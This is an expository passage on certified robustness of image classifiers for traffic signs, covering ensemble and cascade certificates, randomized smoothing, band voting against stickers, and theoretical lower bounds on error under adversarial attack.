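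## What can be guaranteed, and what is impossible?

Ensembles, like systems of rules, can have certificates. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a system labels correctly with a certificate. The true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under the strongest known attack.

### Certificates for several models

Suppose an ensemble gives a reading only if all its members agree. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, point out that one certified member is then enough to rule out a wrong reading. If that member reads a stop sign correctly, its certificate guarantees that it will still output "stop" after any permitted alteration, so the ensemble cannot agree on a wrong answer. An attacker can still make the ensemble abstain by changing another member's output.

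For a majority vote, the simplest certificate requires more than half of the members to be certified individually, for example three out of five. An ensemble that averages its members' raw scores can be certified as if it were one large network. That certificate also rules out a unanimous wrong answer, because the average can favour "stop" over another label only if at least one member does.

Jonas and Evans tested these rules on MNIST digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They trained each network to be robust only for certain digits, with one digit per network in the ten-model ensemble. A single network trained to be robust for all ten digits had a certified accuracy of 72.7%.

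| Ensemble | Certified, requiring agreement | Certified, averaging scores | Abstentions on unaltered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 77.3% | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Five models | 84.1% | 85.3% | 8.1% |
| Ten models | 85.4% | 85.6% | 9.7% |

The last column applies only to the ensembles that require agreement. Jonas and Evans could certify almost no images for majority votes among five models. Each model specialised in two digits, so three of them rarely had certificates for the same image.

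The single network was a weak baseline. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists a single network with a certified accuracy of 95.5% on the same digits at the same limit. One well-trained network therefore had a higher certified accuracy than the ten specialists combined.

An average of networks can have a certificate even when none of its members does. Suppose two networks each favour the right label by a margin of 0.25, and the attacker can change two pixels by up to 0.1 each. The first network's margin changes by 2 per unit of the first pixel and by 1 per unit of the second. The second network's margin changes by 2 per unit of the first pixel and by −1 per unit of the second. In the worst case, each network's margin falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, which is more than 0.25, so the attacker can cause an error in either network. In the average,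 the effects of the second pixel cancel out, so the margin falls by at most 0.2 and the label cannot change.

Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, used this effect to choose weights for the members. With 12 networks and a limit of 0.3 on MNIST, 34% of images had no certified correct answer under their weights, compared with 36% under a plain average.

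### Why a cascade can give false certificates

A *cascade* runs certified models in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer, or the last model's answer if none is certified. Mangal and colleagues proved that the cascade's certificate can be false even if every member's certificates are valid.

Suppose one number describes each sign, and an attacker can shift it by up to 1. Network A labels everything above −0.5 "speed limit", and network B labels everything below 1.5 "stop". Network A misclassifies a stop sign at 0, but its boundary is only 0.5 away, so it gives no certificate. Network B's boundary is 1.5 away, so the cascade returns "stop" with B's certificate. If the attacker shifts the sign to 0.6, A's boundary is 1.1 away, so the cascade returns "speed limit" with A's certificate and never reaches B.

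Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this flaw and ran it on another group's published cascades. The attack reduced the accuracy of one cascade for digits from a supposedly certified 96.3% to 11.2%. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255, it reduced the larger cascade's accuracy from a supposedly certified 64.9% to 58.2%.

They conclude that a cascade is almost always less robust than its best member, but their results support this only for digits. Under attack, the cascade's accuracy fell below its best member's certified accuracy in seven of eight tests on digits and in none of seven on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack could lower the cascade's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

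They also give a valid rule for voting. The winning label needs more certified votes than any rival's certified votes plus all the uncertified votes, because an uncertified member could change its vote to any label. With three certified votes for "stop", one certified vote for "speed limit" and one uncertified vote, the result is safe because 3 is more than 1 + 1.

This rule works best if the members' certified answers overlap just enough to form a majority on as many inputs as possible. Suppose three models each have certified correct answers on half of the inputs. If exactly two models are certified on each input in three quarters of the set, the vote's certified accuracy is 75%. If all three cover the same half, it stays at 50%. Mangal and colleagues found such gains hard to achieve on realistic data.

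### Voting over noisy copies of one image

CARE's vote over noisy copies of an image is an example of *randomized smoothing*, which also works with a single model. According to *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021), Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that this procedure can certify a classifier's answers.

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, and p is above one half, no alteration shorter than R can change the result:

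R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Length means Euclidean length. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the altered image. If the two images are close, most of the copies could have come from either cloud, so a label that wins by a wide margin in one must also win in the other. An alteration of length d can reduce the winning share to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which equals one half when d equals R.

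With σ = 0.5 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula gives these radii:

| Share of noisy copies labelled "stop" | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 |

The system can only estimate p from a sample. Even if all 100 copies in a sample get the same label, the certified radius is at most 0.75 at 99.9% confidence. With 1,000 copies the maximum is 1.23, and with 100,000 it is 1.91. Large certified radii therefore require as many network runs as CARE used.

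These radii are small compared with the change a sticker makes to an image. If a sticker covers 5% of a 32-by-32-pixel colour image and changes each colour value under it by half of the full range, the total change has a length of about 6.2, almost ten times the radius for p = 90%. More noise would increase σ, but it would also make the signs harder to read.

An ensemble can increase the radius by making the answers steadier under noise. As Mangal and colleagues describe, Yang and colleagues (2022) averaged the raw scores of several networks and certified the average with randomized smoothing. For a baseline in a simple model, suppose noise makes each network's margin for "stop" follow a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1. A single network then answers "stop" on 84% of noisy copies, which gives a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5.

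If the margins of any two networks have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation of the margin to 0.77. The share of copies labelled "stop" rises to 90% and the radius to 0.65. At this correlation, the radius cannot exceed 0.71, however many networks the ensemble contains. With a correlation of 0.8, five networks give a radius of only 0.55.

### Voting over partly covered copies

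Stickers are large changes to a small area, so a certificate against them should cover any change within an area of limited size. One way to get such a certificate is to classify many copies of the image, each showing only a small part of it.

Suppose the image is 32 pixels wide. The system makes 32 copies, each showing a different band of four adjacent columns, with bands that run off one edge continuing at the other. A classifier labels each copy, and the labels are counted as votes. A sticker five columns wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands. At worst, eight votes move from "stop" to the second most common label, which reduces the lead by 16. If "stop" leads by more than 16 votes, for example by 25 to 7, no sticker of that width can change the result, whatever its pattern or position. For stickers s columns wide and bands b columns wide, the condition is

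lead > 2 × (s + b − 1)

The classifier has to recognise a sign from an eighth of its width, so it will make more errors on unaltered signs. Wider bands make the sign easier to recognise, but each sticker then overlaps more bands.

A second sticker of the same width can remove the guarantee. Two side by side can touch 16 bands, so "stop" would need a lead of more than 32 votes, and there are only 32 copies. Eykholt and colleagues put several stickers on one sign, and their poster covered an entire sign. The certificate also assumes that the detector has already found the sign and cropped the image correctly, so it does not protect against a hiding attack.

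### An ensemble is also a single classifier

A fixed ensemble turns an image into a label, however many networks it contains, so it is a single classifier and any limit that applies to every possible classifier applies to it. The same is true of a system that adds rules or a context checker, if all its parts use the same camera image. Choosing the members at random changes the problem only within the bounds that Dbouk and Shanbhag proved.

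A context checker takes the whole camera image as input, so the limit depends on whether the attacker can alter the surroundings as well as the sign.

Awasthi and colleagues note that a classifier with more than one label has a boundary where its answer changes, and that it cannot certify any input closer to this boundary than the attack limit. No useful classifier can therefore offer the same certified radius everywhere. How much this limit matters depends on how many real signs lie near the boundary.

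### Accurate but not robust

The *Bayes-optimal classifier* chooses the more probable label for every possible measurement, so no classifier makes fewer errors on unaltered inputs, but it can still be extremely vulnerable to small adversarial changes.

Suppose each sign has a measurement between 0 and 20, and stop signs and speed limit signs are equally common. The range consists of 200 stripes, each 0.1 wide. In odd-numbered stripes, 99% of the signs are stop signs, and in even-numbered stripes, 99% are speed limit signs. Half of all signs measure below 10, and 90% of these are in odd stripes. Of the half above 10, 90% are in even stripes.

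The Bayes-optimal classifier labels signs in odd stripes "stop" and signs in even stripes "speed limit", with an error rate of 1%. But an attacker who can shift the measurement by 0.1 can move any sign into a neighbouring stripe, which raises the error rate to 100%.

A cruder classifier does not use the stripes and labels every sign below 10 as "stop". Without an attack, it misclassifies 10.8% of signs. The same attack hardly changes this figure, because it can affect only the few signs close to 10. The stripes are like the non-robust features that DVERGE is designed to separate. Training only for ordinary accuracy favours the first classifier.

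### The best possible classifier under attack

The *adversarial Bayes classifier* has the lowest error rate when the attacker makes the most harmful permitted change to every input. For two kinds of sign and shifts of up to ε, it minimises

share of signs that are stop signs within ε of the "speed limit" region + share that are speed limit signs within ε of the "stop" region

Awasthi and colleagues proved that a classifier that minimizes error under attack exists under general conditions. It is harder to find than the Bayes-optimal classifier, which can choose the best label for each measurement separately, because the error at one point under attack depends on the labels of all the points around it.

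*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) describes the solution as a set of separated regions, one for each label. The classifier keeps the regions at least 2ε apart and places them to contain as many correctly labelled inputs as possible. An input in one of these regions stays on the right side of the boundary after any shift of up to ε.

A practical defence for simple classifiers, based on this idea, removes the fewest training examples needed to leave those with different labels at least 2ε apart, then trains on the rest. On nine datasets, this increased the average change needed to fool a *nearest-neighbour classifier*, which copies the label of the most similar training example, by a factor of 1.2 to 4.7.

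Accuracy and robustness do not always conflict. In the bell-curve model of Dobriban and colleagues, the same classification rule is best with or without an attack if both classes are equally common, although it makes more errors under attack. If the class centres are four standard deviations apart, the error rate is 2.3% without an attack, 15.9% when the attacker can shift measurements by one standard deviation, and 50% when the attacker can shift them by two.

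*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives an example in which one class is twice as common as the other and the two overlap over the whole measurement range, from −1 to 1. The lowest possible error rate is 22% without an attack, and it rises as the attacker can shift measurements further. Once the attacker can shift them by about 0.22, or 11% of the range, the best classifier ignores the measurement and uses only the prior, always choosing the more common class.

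Several classifiers can be equally robust to attack but differ in accuracy when there is no attack. Frank gives an example in which measurements are spread evenly between −1 and 1. One label has a 75% probability below zero, and the other has a 75% probability above it. If the attacker can shift measurements by 0.3, any boundary between −0.3 and 0.3 gives the same error rate under attack. Without an attack, the error rate is 25% with a boundary at zero and 32.5% with one at 0.3.

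### Counting pairs that an attacker can make identical

One can prove a minimum error rate for all classifiers without examining any of them. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) starts with a pair of inputs, one from each class, that an attacker can make indistinguishable. Any classifier must give both altered inputs the same label, so it gets at least one wrong.

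If the attacker can shift each measurement by ε, two inputs up to 2ε apart can meet in the middle. The bound comes from finding as many such pairs as possible without using any input twice. This is a problem in *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here, matching two inputs is free if they are within 2ε of each other and costs 1 if they are not. For equally common classes:

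lowest possible error = ½ × largest share of stop signs that can be paired with a different speed limit sign within 2ε

In the stripes example, the attacker can pair every speed limit sign below 10 with a nearby stop sign, and every stop sign above 10 with a nearby speed limit sign. These pairs include 21.6% of all stop signs, so every classifier has an error rate of at least 10.8%. The crude classifier's error rate is so close to this bound that no ensemble could do noticeably better.

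The bound is exact if every possible classifier is allowed and the true distributions are known. For images, researchers have to estimate these distributions from a limited number of examples. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives related bounds from the geometry of high-dimensional data. It also suggests that designers should replace the usual adversarial training on ordinary data with ordinary training on adversarially altered data.

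### A ceiling of 67%?

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimated how much accuracy any classifier can keep on real image sets when inputs may be altered within a set limit. They first spread each input's probability evenly over all its allowed alterations, which blurs the classes and makes them overlap more. They then count as an error every input too close to the boundary between the blurred classes, and add the errors that overlap causes elsewhere.

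One estimate of the maximum certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, is 67.49%. The best certified result had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which by this estimate left little room for improvement. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the estimated maximum was 85.72%, and a network reached 84.24%.

However, some classifiers can exceed the formula's maximum, because the formula assumes that the boundary lies where the blurred classes are equally probable, and a different boundary can be better. In an example from Frank, a rare class with 10% of the inputs lies between −¼ and ¼, and the common class fills the rest of the range from −1 to 1. For shifts of up to ⅛, Zhang and Sun's formula gives a maximum of about 84%. But a classifier that always chooses the common class is right 90% of the time under any alteration, because its answer never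 changes.

The supposed maximum for CIFAR-10 also looks too low. Frank mentions a network that kept 71% accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255, which include every change of up to 2/255. This accuracy is not certified, so a stronger attack might reduce it. But people cannot see a change of 2/255, so their accuracy should stay the same. Zhang and Sun estimate that the best possible classifier would misclassify at most about 5% of the unaltered images. If people come anywhere near that, they far exceed the supposed maximum.

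One likely cause is the way Zhang and Sun estimated the distributions. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and their method smooths between the available images, which can create overlap between classes that are really separate. In response to the argument that real image classes are well separated, they say that photography and compression lose information, so some uncertainty is unavoidable. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images. Such disagreement limits accuracy, but it doesn't mean that tiny changes to an image must cause many more errors.

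### People can read the altered signs

By definition, a person still reads an adversarial example correctly. If an attacker could make a stop sign and a speed limit sign look identical, people could not tell them apart either. An attacker who can only make alterations that leave the sign readable cannot make two different signs look identical, so the pairing bound is zero. The errors in the sticker experiment therefore came from the classifiers, not from a limit on all classifiers.

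This argument assumes that the camera records as much detail as a person sees. A distant sign may cover only a few pixels, and the difference between two speed limits can disappear in the recording. In those frames, the classes do overlap, and the system has to wait until the car is closer.

A classifier's accuracy on ordinary signs is weak evidence of its accuracy on unusual signs that people can still read. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) distinguish the inputs that occur in the data from the wider set that a person could label. A Bayes-optimal classifier gives the best answer for every input that occurs, but its answers elsewhere are arbitrary. If stickered signs never occur in the data, a classifier can therefore be perfect on ordinary signs and wrong on every stickered one. If the data covered everything that a person could recognise as a sign, a Bayes-optimal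 classifier would have no adversarial examples.

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to find. Awasthi and colleagues cite research on tasks that are easy to learn in the ordinary sense but computationally infeasible to learn robustly. An ensemble or a prior could therefore help by making a robust classifier easier to find, even though it cannot overcome a limit that applies to all classifiers.

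### Information the attacker cannot alter

The pairing argument changes if the system also has information that the attacker cannot influence, such as a map. Two signs now form a pair only if the attacker can make them look identical and the map gives the same information about both places. With z as the map's information, the lowest possible error becomes

sum over all z of P(z) × lowest possible error among signs with that z

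Suppose the attacker is so powerful that the camera image is worthless, and that stop signs and speed limit signs are equally common overall. Any classifier that uses only the camera is wrong at least 50% of the time. Now suppose the map shows that half of the signs are at junctions, where stop signs outnumber speed limit signs by 200 to 1, and the other half are on stretches of road where the odds are reversed. A system that uses only the map is wrong on one sign in 201, or about 0.5%, regardless of how the attacker alters the signs.

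A second camera aimed at the same sign adds much less, because the same stickers appear in both images. A lidar adds more, but only if the attacker cannot make the sign look the same to both sensors.

As with any strong scene prior, the remaining errors all happen at the few places with an unusual sign. To read those signs correctly, the system has to give the camera some weight, which lets an attacker influence the result everywhere else. The map is also outside the attacker's control only if the car knows its own location, so an attacker who can falsify the satellite positioning signal can make the car look up the wrong place.
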